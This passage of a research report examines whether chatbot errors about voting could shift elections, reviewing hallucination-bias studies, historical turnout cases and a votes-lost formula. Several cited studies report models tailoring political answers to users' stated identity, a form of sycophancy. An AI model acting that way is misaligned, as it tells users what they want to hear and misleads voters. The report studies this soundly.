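2. Four models answered the question using only the article. They were small versions of Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.
3. A detection program compared each sentence of each answer with the article. Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as a hallucination if the article did not support it or contradicted it.
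4. A second program, a classifier trained on the labelled articles, marked each hallucinated sentence as left-leaning or right-leaning.
5. The researchers tested whether the share of left-leaning sentences differed from 50 per cent, the share they would expect if hallucinations had no political direction.

The share of sentences containing hallucinations ranged from 7.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 21.3 per cent for DeepSeek. The source of the article made little difference. The three small models hallucinated slightly more often about left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, and GPT-4o-mini hallucinated equally often about both.

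The political direction of the hallucinated sentences was much less even. The classifier marked 67.5 per cent of them as left-leaning, with little variation between models. When the article came from the right, the share was still 63.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that models add left-leaning content when they depart from the source, whatever its politics.

### Problems with the classifier

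This conclusion depends on the classifier, which scores 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On articles it had not seen, it recognised 77 per cent of those from the left and 70 per cent of those from the right. Wang and colleagues argue that such errors cannot explain their result, because the classifier leaned only slightly left in that test, marking 53.4 per cent of a balanced set as left-leaning, and random mistakes would pull the result towards 50 per cent. If the classifier made the same mistakes on sentences as on articles, their argument would hold, and the true left-leaning share would be even higher, at about 80 per cent.

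But single sentences are very different from articles. The classifier was trained on headlines and the openings of articles, up to a few hundred words at a time, and none of the articles came from the centre. Many hallucinated sentences may have no political content, such as one that gives the wrong day for a hearing. The classifier still had to label each one left or right, and nobody knows which label it tends to give short, bland sentences.

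Misclassified neutral sentences could produce a result like this even if the models had no political tendency. If 60 per cent of the hallucinated sentences were neutral and the classifier marked three quarters of those as left-leaning, while the other 40 per cent were evenly divided between left and right, 65 per cent would count as left-leaning. That is close to what Wang and colleagues found. These proportions are invented, but the published results don't rule them out.

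One reason for caution about these results is that the source's leaning affected the classifier's labels much less for hallucinated sentences than for whole articles. The classifier labelled 77 per cent of whole articles from left-leaning sources and 30 per cent of those from right-leaning sources as left-leaning, a difference of 47 points. For hallucinated sentences, the published figures imply about 70 per cent and 63 per cent, a difference of only 7 points. The models may invent left-leaning material whatever they are reading, or a single sentence may give the classifier so little information that it usually labels the sentence left-leaning.

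Wang and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by running the same classifier on the sentences that were not hallucinations, which made up most of the answers. If it had also labeled two thirds of those sentences left-leaning, the apparent drift would have had nothing to do with hallucination. If those sentences had instead matched the political leanings of their sources, the case for a leftward drift would have been much stronger. The paper's most serious weakness is that it reports no such comparison.

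Its defence of the questions is also incomplete. Llama 3 wrote them all, so they could have reflected its tendencies. Wang and colleagues point out that Llama's hallucinations leaned left the least, at 64.2 per cent, which is good evidence that the questions did not affect Llama more than the others. But all four models answered the same questions, so slanted wording could have pushed them all in the same direction.

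The study's evidence about causes is inconclusive. The researchers found that the three small models were about twice as uncertain about their next word in hallucinated sentences as in supported ones. This supports the common view that models invent things when they are guessing. Greater uncertainty also went with more left-leaning labels for DeepSeek and Llama, as one would expect if guesses revealed a political tendency, but not for Mistral.

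Even if the drift is real, it may not apply to the chatbots people used in the 2026 midterms. Three of the four models tested were very small, the fourth, GPT-4o-mini, was a cheap model from 2024, and all are far behind current systems. GPT-4o-mini hallucinated much less often than the others, but a similar share of its hallucinations leaned left, so a better model might make fewer errors without making them more balanced.

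### Left-leaning words and lost votes

A false statement in left-leaning language can hurt a left-wing party. Suppose a model generates the false claim that a Democratic candidate has promised to abolish private health insurance. A classifier of political slant would probably mark the claim as left-leaning, but it could lose the candidate votes among people who like their insurance.

The method would be even less useful for procedural errors. A wrong registration deadline has no ideology, but the classifier would still have to label it left or right, and the label would not show who lost a vote. *Directional Hallucinations* is therefore weak evidence about the political leaning of what models invent, and it does not measure whether their errors favour one party.

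Tests of facts about named parties give more direct evidence, and they do not show a simple advantage for the left. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested a GPT model on facts about German parties and found that it had false beliefs about left-leaning parties more often than about others, and none about the centre-right CDU/CSU or the far-right AfD. The model was also best at rejecting false claims about the AfD, followed by the Left Party. This second result is ambiguous because the researchers found that the model rejected claims about the AfD too readily, which would lead it to reject false claims as well as true ones. The pattern still resembles the one Dormuth and colleagues found in Wahl.Chat, which misstated the Greens' positions most often and the AfD's least.

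Error rates may also differ between large and small parties, or between the centre and the extremes. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a study by Lerner and Yvon of how well models translate speeches in the European Parliament. The models translated speeches from the traditional parties of left and right better than those from the radical left, the far right and the Greens. An audit that reported only a left–right average could have missed this difference.

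### Whether the asker's politics change the answer

In all these tests, every user got the same answer, or the user's politics were assumed to make no difference. But real users reveal their politics, sometimes on purpose. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for sources from progressive groups and for help voting strategically to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican, in the primary for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. Bass and Raman advanced to the general election, and Pratt lost. A voter with other politics would presumably have asked for different sources and got different advice. That is reasonable for advice, but it would be a serious problem if the deadlines a chatbot gave also changed with the user's politics.

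In the largest relevant study, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions nearly every day from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 basic questions and varied each one, sometimes by opening with a statement such as "I am a Democrat", "I am a Republican" or "I am Hispanic". To compare the answers, they converted each one into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and calculated the distance between the lists. A distance of 0 means two lists match, and 1 means they have nothing in common.

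Every model's answers changed somewhat with the user's stated identity. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers changed the most and GPT-4's generally the least, while GPT-4o's varied especially strongly with the user's party. The changes were largest for questions that called for analysis of the election or concerned the candidates. Answers to questions about the election process, such as when the presidential election takes place, varied so little that Cen and colleagues used them as the baseline for the other topics.

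In one typical example, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the healthcare debate to a self-declared Democrat, it began with the Democrats' support for wider and more affordable coverage. For a Republican, it put more weight on Republican aims such as less government involvement and more consumer choice. Both answers contained much the same facts but differed in order and emphasis.

The low variation on election-process questions is reassuring but does not prove that Democrats and Republicans got equally accurate answers. Cen and colleagues measured how similar the answers were, not whether they were correct. Two answers that differ only in giving 5 October or 15 October as a deadline would count as almost identical, while two correct answers in different words could count as less similar. Some of the variation was also unrelated to identity, because several models' answers to an identical question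 changed from day to day. The 16 process questions were about the presidential election in general, so they did not cover the state rules that cause the most trouble.

Newer models' answers can change much more with what users say about themselves. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) gave six models questions from opinion surveys and varied only what the user said about themselves. On 500 questions that strongly divide the parties, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70 to 77 per cent of the time when the user gave no identity. This fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

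Törnberg and Schimmel think the models treat an ordinary survey question as coming from a researcher who expects a liberal answer. When they asked the models which answer a user with no stated identity wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time. The models' reports about themselves may not reveal what drives their answers. Whatever the explanation, a test that finds a model left-leaning when nobody has stated a party does not show what answers a Republican user will get.

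Voting rules are matters of fact, and models seem to adapt less to the user when the facts are settled. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk before asking about a topic. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with users on every side, Google's Gemma took no position with anyone, and Grok adapted its answers to conservatives but not to liberals. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time, though it did not simply agree with them, and almost never took one with anyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user the same position. The exception, Grok, adapted most to users who were sceptical about climate change.

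Most chatbots would probably give a Democrat and a Republican the same mail-ballot deadline, because the date is a settled fact. Their answers are more likely to differ on whether mail voting is secure, because the evidence is clear but the subject is politically charged. Timoneda didn't ask about either topic. The results can also go out of date quickly. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberals and conservatives, but Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives.

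### From a gap between groups to partisan tilt

The Spanish gap is large and well documented, but it does not show that chatbots' errors hurt either party. To estimate the effect on the parties, a researcher would also need to know how many people in each group ask chatbots about voting, how many lose their vote by relying on a bad answer, and how those people would have voted.

The number of people who use chatbots in each language can matter more than the error rate. Suppose 95,000 people in a state asked about voting in English and 5,000 in Spanish. At the rates in ISD's audit, 12 per cent of the English answers and 18 per cent of the Spanish ones would be outdated or inaccurate. English speakers would get 11,400 of these answers and Spanish speakers 900, only 300 of which would be due to the higher error rate in Spanish. Spanish speakers would face the greater risk per person, but most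 of the people affected would speak English, and their politics would probably determine which party, if any, the errors favoured.

There are no good figures for chatbot use by language or party. *Polistemics* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 13 per cent of eligible voters used conversational AI during Britain's 2024 general election, but that national total does not show which voters they were. It is just as uncertain how much different voters rely on chatbots. Someone with few other sources in Spanish may depend more on a chatbot, but a person who gets a vague answer may also be more likely to call the election office.

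The political preferences of Spanish-speaking users are also unknown. The Star's *Voting rights groups worry AI models are generating inaccurate and misleading responses* (2024) reported shortly before the presidential election that both parties were courting Spanish-speaking voters heavily. People who ask a chatbot in Spanish are also only a subset of Spanish speakers. About 42 million people in the United States speak Spanish at home, but some are too young to vote or are not citizens, and many others also speak English and may use it with a chatbot.

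Any drop in turnout caused by the language gap falls on Spanish-speaking voters, who already get less help from chatbots than English speakers do. The gap is therefore a problem of equal access to voting, whichever party it affects.

None of the audits of chatbot answers about voting procedures measured what is needed to calculate whether errors hurt one party more than another. ISD, States United, CDT and the AI Democracy Projects all scored answers to questions that researchers had written. They did not observe how often each party's supporters ask those questions, whether anyone believed the answers, or whether those who did went on to vote. ISD sent each question without any earlier conversation or user profile, so its results cannot show whether chatbots answer differently when they know a user's politics. States United used an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing, but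 that account received only lists of links, so this test could not show it either.

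## What wrong voting information does to voters' behaviour

The best evidence of how voters respond to wrong information comes from American elections held before chatbots existed, in which a confusing ballot, a faulty list, a misunderstood law or a moved polling place affected many voters at once. Experiments with chatbots have mostly measured what people know, believe or intend to do.

### A ballot that sent votes to the wrong candidate

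On Election Day in November 2000, Palm Beach County, Florida, used a new ballot for the presidential race. Theresa LePore, the election supervisor, reportedly spread the names over two columns so that the type could be larger. Voters punched a hole in the middle, between the columns. The first hole was for George W. Bush, the Republican at the top of the left column, and the second was for Pat Buchanan of the small Reform Party, at the top of the right column. Al Gore, the Democrat, was second on the left, but his hole was the third. A Gore supporter who read only the left column might therefore punch the second hole and vote for Buchanan, while a Bush supporter who read it the same way would still punch the correct hole.

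Buchanan got 3,407 votes in the county's first count, about 2,800 more than analysts expected from results elsewhere in Florida. To find out whether the ballot was the cause, Wand, Shotts and colleagues, in *The Butterfly Did It* (2001), compared Election Day votes with the county's absentee votes, which were cast on a ballot with a different layout. Among people who voted for the Democratic Senate candidate, 10.2 in every 1,000 chose Buchanan on Election Day, compared with 1.7 in every 1,000 on absentee ballots. The Senate candidate had 269,835 Election Day votes, so the difference comes to about 2,300 mistaken votes. Nearly 90 per cent of the same candidate's absentee voters chose Gore, which suggests that at least 2,000 of the mistaken votes were meant for him. Bush won the presidency by carrying Florida by 537 votes.

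Buchanan's share did not differ significantly between absentee and Election Day ballots in any other Florida county, so political differences between absentee and in-person voters probably don't explain the gap. Real enthusiasm for Buchanan is also an unlikely explanation, since it would have had to exist among Democrats who voted on Election Day but not among those who voted absentee. Wand and colleagues were unpaid expert witnesses in one of the lawsuits over the ballot, but their comparisons are strong enough that this is little reason to doubt the result.

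Fewer than one in a hundred of these Democratic voters made the mistake. Officials counted all 2,300 votes, so the mistake did not reduce participation, but it tilted the count towards Bush by at least 2,000 votes. Gore may have lost more in total, because the calculation leaves out ballots that officials rejected because the voter had punched two holes.

The ballot case shows that a design fault with no political purpose can hurt one side almost exclusively. But its error rate is a poor guide to the effect of chatbot errors, because the ballot misled people as they voted, when nobody was likely to correct them. A chatbot's answer usually reaches a voter earlier, which leaves more time for a correction.

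### Voters wrongly listed as having moved

The Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a non-profit run by member states, compares voter rolls with other official records. In October 2017 it told Wisconsin that 341,855 registered voters might have moved. Officials sent each of them a postcard asking them to confirm their address. Only 6,153 did, and the state removed the other 335,702 from its rolls. After some of these people turned up to vote in February 2018, the state restored 12,133 registrations. It put most of the others on separate lists at polling places, where anyone who had not moved could sign and vote.

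Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021), in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, obtained lists of voters thought to have moved for a random sample of places and matched them with voting records. They estimate that at least 4 per cent of the people listed voted in 2018 at the address they had supposedly left. The true error rate must be higher, because the estimate leaves out people who had not moved and did not vote.

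The errors were more common among minority voters. About 2.7 per cent of white people on the lists voted at their old address, compared with 6.5 per cent of minorities on the lists. The gap shrank by about a third when the researchers compared people within the same municipality. They suspect the cause is frequent moving, which makes it harder to tell which address is the latest, and they found no sign of deliberate targeting. They did not measure party affiliation. Black voters mostly support Democrats, so Democrats were probably more likely to be wrongly listed, but the overall rate implies that most of the wrongly listed voters were white.

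This estimate covers only people who voted, so it doesn't show how many others gave up. Even without the special lists, these voters could have registered again on Election Day, which Wisconsin allows. In a state with an earlier registration deadline, the same mistake could have kept them from voting.

The postcards show how poorly an official correction can work. About 6,000 people confirmed that they had not moved, but at least 21,000 others who had apparently not moved never replied. Some people told reporters they took the card for junk mail or a scam, and others said it never came. A voter misled by a chatbot may likewise ignore a correct notice from the election office, although someone who has just asked about voting is probably more likely to read it.

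### Texans who thought they lacked identification

In the 2014 midterms, Texas required people voting in person to show one of seven kinds of photo ID. That year Pete Gallego, a Democratic congressman, lost the state's 23rd district to Will Hurd, a Republican, by 2,422 votes. For *The Texas Voter ID Law and the 2014 Election* (2015), Hobby, Jones and colleagues surveyed 400 registered voters in the district who had not voted.

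Of these non-voters, 12.8 per cent agreed that lacking an accepted document was a reason they had not voted, and 5.8 per cent called it the main reason. But when interviewers asked about the accepted documents, only 2.7 per cent of the whole sample had none. More than nine in ten of those who blamed a lack of identification had a valid document. Of the older cases, this most closely resembles a chatbot leaving an accepted document off its list, as four of five models did with North Carolina's student cards in 2024.

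The survey is weaker evidence of lost votes than it first appears. Four months after the election, interviewers read out a list of possible reasons for not voting, and people could agree with several. The most common reason, given by 38.5 per cent, was being too busy. About half of those who cited identification had no preferred candidate for Congress, so many of them might have stayed at home anyway. It is also unclear where they got the false belief.

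Nationwide records from 2008 to 2018 show no significant fall in turnout after states adopted strict identification laws, overall or among supporters of either party. That suggests confusion stops fewer people from voting than the survey's percentages imply. However, Endres and Panagopoulos (2021) point out that campaigns to explain the new laws could have raised turnout and so hidden a negative effect.

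Hobby and colleagues also asked the non-voters whom they would have voted for. They concluded that the law hurt Gallego much more than Hurd and might have cost Gallego the seat. The answers for three races make the partisan effect look less certain:

| Preferred candidate, 2014 | All 400 non-voters | Lack of ID was a reason (about 51 people) | Lack of ID was the main reason (about 23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
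| Congress | Democrat 40.5%, Republican 17.1% | Democrat 39.7%, Republican 9.9% | Democrat 54.2%, Republican 9.1% |
| Lieutenant governor | Democrat 30.5%, Republican 29.7% | Democrat 29.2%, Republican 20.8% | Democrat 36.5%, Republican 19.8% |
| Governor | Democrat 35.8%, Republican 30.3% | Democrat 27.3%, Republican 28.0% | Democrat 30.0%, Republican 34.3% |

Among people who cited identification, about 20 supported Gallego and five supported Hurd, a four-to-one lead. Non-voters in general also preferred Gallego by more than two to one, and so few people cited identification that the difference between the two ratios could easily be chance. In the race for governor, the people who cited identification leaned very slightly Republican, so the same confusion could have hurt the Democrat in one race and made almost no difference in another on the same ballot.

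*The Texas Voter ID Law and the 2016 Election*, a later University of Houston study, surveyed people in the same district and in Harris County who had not voted in 2016. It reports that most had a valid document, but that confusion again kept some people from voting and affected Latino voters most.

### An unfamiliar polling place

For California's 2003 election on whether to recall its governor, Los Angeles County cut its polling places from about 5,000 to 2,000 to save money, according to Binghamton University. *Turning Out to Vote* (Brady and McNulty, 2011) used this as a natural experiment, comparing voters whose polling place changed with voters who kept theirs. Being assigned a new polling place reduced voting at polling places by 3.03 percentage points and raised absentee voting by 1.18 points, so their overall turnout fell by 1.85 points.

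Moving polling places had a small partisan effect. County officials had moved them equally often for both parties' voters, but registered Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be deterred by the change. Brady and McNulty estimate that a difference of this size might decide one in 200 contested elections for the House of Representatives.

Some voters stayed away because the new polling place was farther off, and others because they had to find out where it was. *Polling Place Location and the Costs of Voting* (Bagwe, Margitic and Stashko, 2026) uses the earlier study's figures to separate the two effects. When the new polling place was a mile from the old one, a registered voter's chance of voting fell by about 4 per cent, of which 1.8 per cent was due to the search and 2.2 per cent to the distance. Turnout was 55.1 per cent, so the search lowered it by about one percentage point.

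The search effect is more relevant to chatbot errors, since a wrong address doesn't move the real polling place farther away. But it probably understates the harm to someone who believes a wrong address. Voters in Los Angeles had to find one new place, while someone sent to the wrong building by a chatbot must first discover the mistake and then find the right place before the polls close.

The number of votes lost to a wrong polling-place address also depends on whether voters can vote another way. Bagwe and colleagues analysed the records of more than 15 million registered voters in Pennsylvania and Georgia in 2018, comparing people who lived near each other but on opposite sides of a precinct boundary. An extra mile to the polling place reduced in-person voting by 2.8 percentage points in Pennsylvania and 1.4 in Georgia. In Georgia, where anyone could vote by mail without giving a reason,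 more people did so and overall turnout did not measurably fall. Turnout did fall in Pennsylvania, which then required an excuse for voting by mail. A wrong address would probably do less harm where voters still have an alternative, although on Election Day it is usually too late to request a mail ballot.

### Letters with correct information

Researchers can send a notice to a random sample of voters and then check official records to see who voted. This is a stronger method than asking people why they stayed at home, but the notices in these experiments were accurate. *The Effects of Voter ID Notification on Voter Turnout* (Green, Citrin and Levy, 2016) describes a large field experiment that tested letters about identification rules in counties along the Tennessee-Virginia border and in precincts with many Black voters in Roanoke and Knoxville.

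In Tennessee, a notice worded as a warning raised turnout by 1.5 percentage points, to 33.4 per cent, according to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. Endres and Panagopoulos (2018) describe the effects in Virginia as generally small increases. J-PAL suggests that warnings may work better where the law is stricter, but says the findings support no single theory and need replication elsewhere. Later experiments in Virginia also found minimal effects from educational postcards, although the samples left out people who vote regularly.

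Postcards about registration had effects of similar size. Huber and colleagues cite experiments in which states sent them to people who were probably eligible but not registered. The cards raised registration by about two percentage points in Delaware and Oregon and by about one point in Pennsylvania.

These small effects do not mean that wrong information would have an equally small effect in the other direction. A letter's effect is an average over everyone who was sent one, including people who threw it away and people who already knew the rule. Suppose a state writes to 10,000 people and gains 150 votes, an increase of 1.5 percentage points. If all those votes came from 1,000 people who read the letter and learned something they needed, the effect on that group was 15 points. A modest average can therefore hide a large effect on a few people. Some of the gain from real letters may also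 have come from the reminder that there was an election.

Voters who know that their driving licence is accepted as ID for voting gain little from being told so, but might not vote if they come to believe that it isn't. Researchers could hardly test this by giving real voters false rules before an election, because the experiment might stop some of them from voting.

### What people learn from chatbots

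In the largest trials of what people learn about politics from chatbots, the chatbots improved people's knowledge on average. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports these trials, which were run mainly by researchers at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. In the first trial, 1,147 people in the UK rated how far they agreed with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, half of them true and half false. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.

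After doing research with a chatbot or a search engine, people were more likely to believe the true statements and less likely to believe the false ones. The changes were well under half a point on a seven-point scale and about the same for both tools. The two may still differ modestly, because the range of plausible differences was wider than the range the researchers had defined in advance as negligible. In further trials with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to agree with the user did not noticeably change what people believed.

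The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sums up these results by saying that chatbots left people "better informed, not worse". That fairly describes the average, but some people can end up worse informed even when the average rises. If 88 of 100 people get the right answer about a deadline and 12 get a wrong one, the group will know more overall, but the 12 may still miss the deadline. The trials also covered national issues that many websites discuss, not the local voting rules that chatbots most often get wrong.

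In a separate survey just after Britain's general election of July 2024, Luettgau and colleagues asked people about their use of chatbots. Of those who had used one for political information, 87 per cent found it accurate, so many would probably not have suspected a plausible mistake. Most of these users said the information had not affected whether they would vote, but about 32 per cent felt encouraged to vote and about 8 per cent felt discouraged. The survey does not show whether the information that discouraged people was wrong or whether those people stayed at home.

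### Accurate rebuttals and false rumours

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether AI-written text could protect voters from false rumours about elections. The participants were 5,432 registered American voters, recruited in the last two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Some talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o that rebutted rumours about either voter fraud or errors on voter rolls, and a much smaller number read an article by GPT-4o that did the same. A control group got AI-written material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that spread such rumours, for example that thousands of non-citizens were registered in Nevada.

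The rebuttals reduced belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with the control group. A week or two later, after the election, the difference was still 0.20 points. Belief in other rumours on the same topic, which the rebuttal had not covered, also fell by about half a point. Confidence in the national election rose slightly at first, but after the election the researchers could no longer detect a difference. By then the election result had changed many people's confidence, and Republicans had become much more trusting after Trump's victory.

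The control group, which read the rumours without a rebuttal, gives a rough idea of the effect of false information. Its members believed the rumours only about 0.19 points more after reading them than before. That is small compared with the initial gap between the parties, when Republicans averaged about 7.0 and Democrats 2.5. The study had no group that read no rumours, so the change may not be due to the rumours alone. Participants also knew that the researchers were asking them how credible the articles were, which may have made them more sceptical than they would be of a direct answer from a chatbot.

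People had probably heard many claims about voter fraud by October 2024, and most already had an opinion. Few have a firm belief about the deadline for fixing a signature problem on a mail ballot. A wrong date might therefore change what a voter believes much more than a false claim about fraud would, although Linegar and colleagues did not test this.

Larger studies of persuasion are also limited because they measure attitudes rather than voting. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes research on political attitudes with nearly 77,000 people in the UK and 91,000 conversations. Someone can change their mind about a policy without becoming any more or less likely to vote.

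Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that researchers built from data compiled by Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, and tested in 2024 with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. People who used the guide reported a greater increase in their intention to vote than people who used their usual sources. They also chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences. But some people who intend to vote never do, and the university's account gives no figures from voting records. The guide was also designed to be accurate, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the benefits of accurate answers than for the harm from wrong ones.

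### The missing evidence on turnout

No published study appears to have measured turnout among people who got a wrong answer about voting from a chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues describe field data linking chatbot use to later attitudes and behaviour as "extremely sparse". It is therefore unknown how often voters who read a wrong deadline in a chatbot's answer believe it, or how often they then fail to vote.

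Randomly giving some voters access to a chatbot would not be enough to show how its wrong answers affect their behaviour. As *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains, such an experiment measures the effect of being assigned to the conversation, which differs from the effect of what the chatbot said. Two people in the same group can have very different conversations, depending on who they are and what they write. A well-informed voter might ask a precise question, get a correct answer and vote, while a less informed one asks a vague question, gets a wrong answer and stays at home. Comparing the two would exaggerate the harm from the wrong answer, because the well-informed voter was more likely to vote anyway.

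Until there is direct evidence, the older studies give only a rough idea of how much harm to expect, and the harm depends on the kind of error. The fall of one or two points in Los Angeles is a reasonable starting point for errors that make voting less convenient but still possible, such as a wrong polling place on an early-voting day. That estimate would be far too low for people who wrongly believe that registration has closed, as in the Nevada example. The Texas survey suggests that false beliefs about documents can be common even without a chatbot. An error that repeats something voters already believe would prevent fewer additional votes than the number of people it reaches suggests, since some of them would have stayed at home anyway.

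The partisan results generalize less well. The butterfly ballot, the polling-place changes in Los Angeles and the confusion over identification in the 23rd district's House race all seem to have hurt Democrats more, but for different reasons. The butterfly ballot hurt Gore because of the order of the names. In the 23rd district, non-voters in general preferred the Democratic candidate for the House. Only the Los Angeles result suggests a general tendency for Democrats to be more easily put off by obstacles to voting, and it comes from one county in 2003. The two parties' voters have changed considerably since then.

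## How many votes an error could move

Nobody has measured how many votes were lost because of a chatbot error in a real election, but simple arithmetic can put rough limits on the number. Political scientists have done similar calculations for voting laws, which politicians often blame for deciding elections, and have usually found that the laws affect few votes.

### Why voting rules rarely change who wins

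Justin Grimmer and Eitan Hersh argue in *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins* that even a law that changes turnout will rarely change the winner. Most laws affect few people, most of those people vote or stay home as they would have anyway, and the rest are divided between the parties.

In a hypothetical state of a million voters, the Democrat has just won by 51 per cent to 49. The Republican legislature then passes a law that makes voting harder for 4 per cent of the electorate, a group that votes 60 per cent Democratic. Turnout in the group falls by three percentage points, which costs the Democrats 720 votes and the Republicans 480. The law therefore reduces the Democrats' 20,000-vote lead by only 240.

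A real law can have little partisan effect because it affects few ballots. Arizona used to reject the whole ballot of anyone who voted in the wrong precinct, and a Republican Party lawyer told the Supreme Court that changing the rule would put the party at a disadvantage. The rule removed about 3,800 ballots. Grimmer and Hersh, who inferred party from race, estimate that 1,988 were Democratic and 1,812 Republican. By that estimate, Republicans gained fewer than 200 votes in a state that Donald Trump won by more than 90,000 in 2016, though the estimate is uncertain enough that either party might have gained.

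Other laws change turnout a lot but affect both parties' voters about equally. When Orange County, California, began automatically updating the registrations of people who moved within the county, turnout among the movers rose from about 58 to 64 per cent. Of the movers, 52 per cent were Republican, compared with 51 per cent of all registered voters, so the Republican share of the vote rose by only 0.006 percentage points.

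Passing many voting laws at once does not reliably help one party. Grimmer and Hersh estimate that six reforms to make voting easier in Mississippi would raise turnout by about four points. The package could gain the Democrats up to about 26,000 votes if they estimate the effect of postal voting from three states' data, or gain the Republicans about 26,600 if they use only California's.

Grimmer and Hersh make two exceptions. A rule can decide elections if it stops a large, politically uniform group from voting, as Louisiana's 1898 constitution did when it cut registration among Black men in a typical parish from 88 per cent to 1 per cent. Decisions about a few disputed ballots can also matter in a recount, when the result is already known to be nearly tied. In a later summary for the Hoover Institution, they accept that an ordinary law could sometimes influence an outcome, but think the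 effects are too small for lawmakers to predict.

### A formula for chatbot errors

The same reasoning works for a wrong answer about voting. Grimmer and Hersh do not discuss chatbots, and the formula below is an original adaptation, not theirs:

**votes lost = N × u × q × e × f**

**change in margin = votes lost × (d − r)**

- N is the number of registered voters.
- u is the share of them who ask a chatbot about the election.
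- q is the share of those users who ask the question that the chatbot gets wrong.
- e is the share of answers to that question that contain the error.
- f is the share of people given the wrong answer who lose their vote because of it.
- d and r are the shares of the lost votes that would have gone to the Democrat and the Republican.

Suppose a state has 4,000,000 registered voters and 8 per cent of them, or 320,000 people, ask a chatbot about the election. If a tenth of these ask a particular question and 6 per cent of the answers are wrong, 1,920 people get a wrong answer. If a fifth of them lose their vote, turnout falls by 384. If those 384 people would have split 60–40 in favour of the Democrat, the Democrat loses about 230 votes and the Republican about 154, so the margin shifts by about 77 votes towards the Republican.

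The error in this example stops 20 per cent of the people it reaches from voting, compared with 3 per cent for the imaginary law. But the error reaches about one registered voter in 2,000, while the law affects one in 25.

### How many people ask

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 per cent of American adults were using chatbots for information about the midterms. The figure comes from a survey of 5,273 people that the nonpartisan Pew Research Center ran from 12 to 18 October. The survey represents all adults, including some who are not citizens or have not registered to vote, although Wilkins described the result as a share of "US voters". The share among registered voters could be higher, because they tend to follow politics more closely, or lower, because they are older on average. The survey also missed anyone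 who first asked a chatbot in the last two weeks before the election.

Other surveys give very different numbers, largely because their questions differed. A poll in the newsletter anchorchange found that 9 per cent of voters had ever used AI to learn about politics or to decide how to vote. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15 per cent of 1,892 registered voters surveyed in May planned to get political information from chatbots, but some people who plan to do this never do. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that in April about 56 per cent of adults said they never used chatbots to learn about politics. Up to 44 per cent therefore do so at least occasionally, though "politics" covers far more than an election. Pew's figure fits the formula best because Pew asked about a specific election shortly before it took place.

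None of these American figures fully covers people who read an AI answer without opening a chatbot. Pew found that 77 per cent of adults come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). But 0.77 would be too high a value for the formula, because someone who reads a summary about a recipe has not asked how to vote, and in February Google began replacing its summaries on election topics with links. The true share of people exposed to errors is still probably above 8 per cent. anchorchange reports that a British survey, which asked about AI search services as well as chatbots, found that one in five adults had used them for information about the May 2026 elections.

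*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) also reports that 40 per cent of the people who used chatbots for the election, or about 3 per cent of all adults, asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. The share who asked about any one of these cannot be above 40 per cent, give or take the survey's margin of error of nearly six points for this group. The 10 per cent in the example is therefore possible, but it is an assumption.

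Many more users asked about candidates' positions (76 per cent) or checked claims they had heard elsewhere (71 per cent). The formula does not cover errors in those answers. Such errors could change how people vote as well as whether they vote. A voter who switches from one major candidate to the other moves the margin by two votes, while one who stays at home moves it by one.

### How many answers are wrong, and how many votes they cost

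The 6 per cent error rate is the share of English answers to ordinary questions that de la Fuente and colleagues rated inaccurate in June 2026. A further 6 per cent were outdated, so 12 per cent would be just as reasonable and would double the result. Both figures average over many questions and kinds of mistake, whereas e should be the rate of one particular mistake in answers to one question. That rate is probably close to zero for most questions, but it is far above 6 per cent for a few. The audit also weighted all six models equally, although some chatbots have many more users than others.

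The value of f is the weakest part of the calculation, because no study has measured it. It is the share of people given the wrong answer who would have voted but didn't because of the error. If half of those given the wrong answer were going to stay at home anyway, an f of 20 per cent means that the error stopped two fifths of the rest, which seems too high for most mistakes. When Los Angeles moved its polling places, turnout among the affected voters fell by about two percentage points. An f of 2 per cent would reduce the 384 lost votes to 38.

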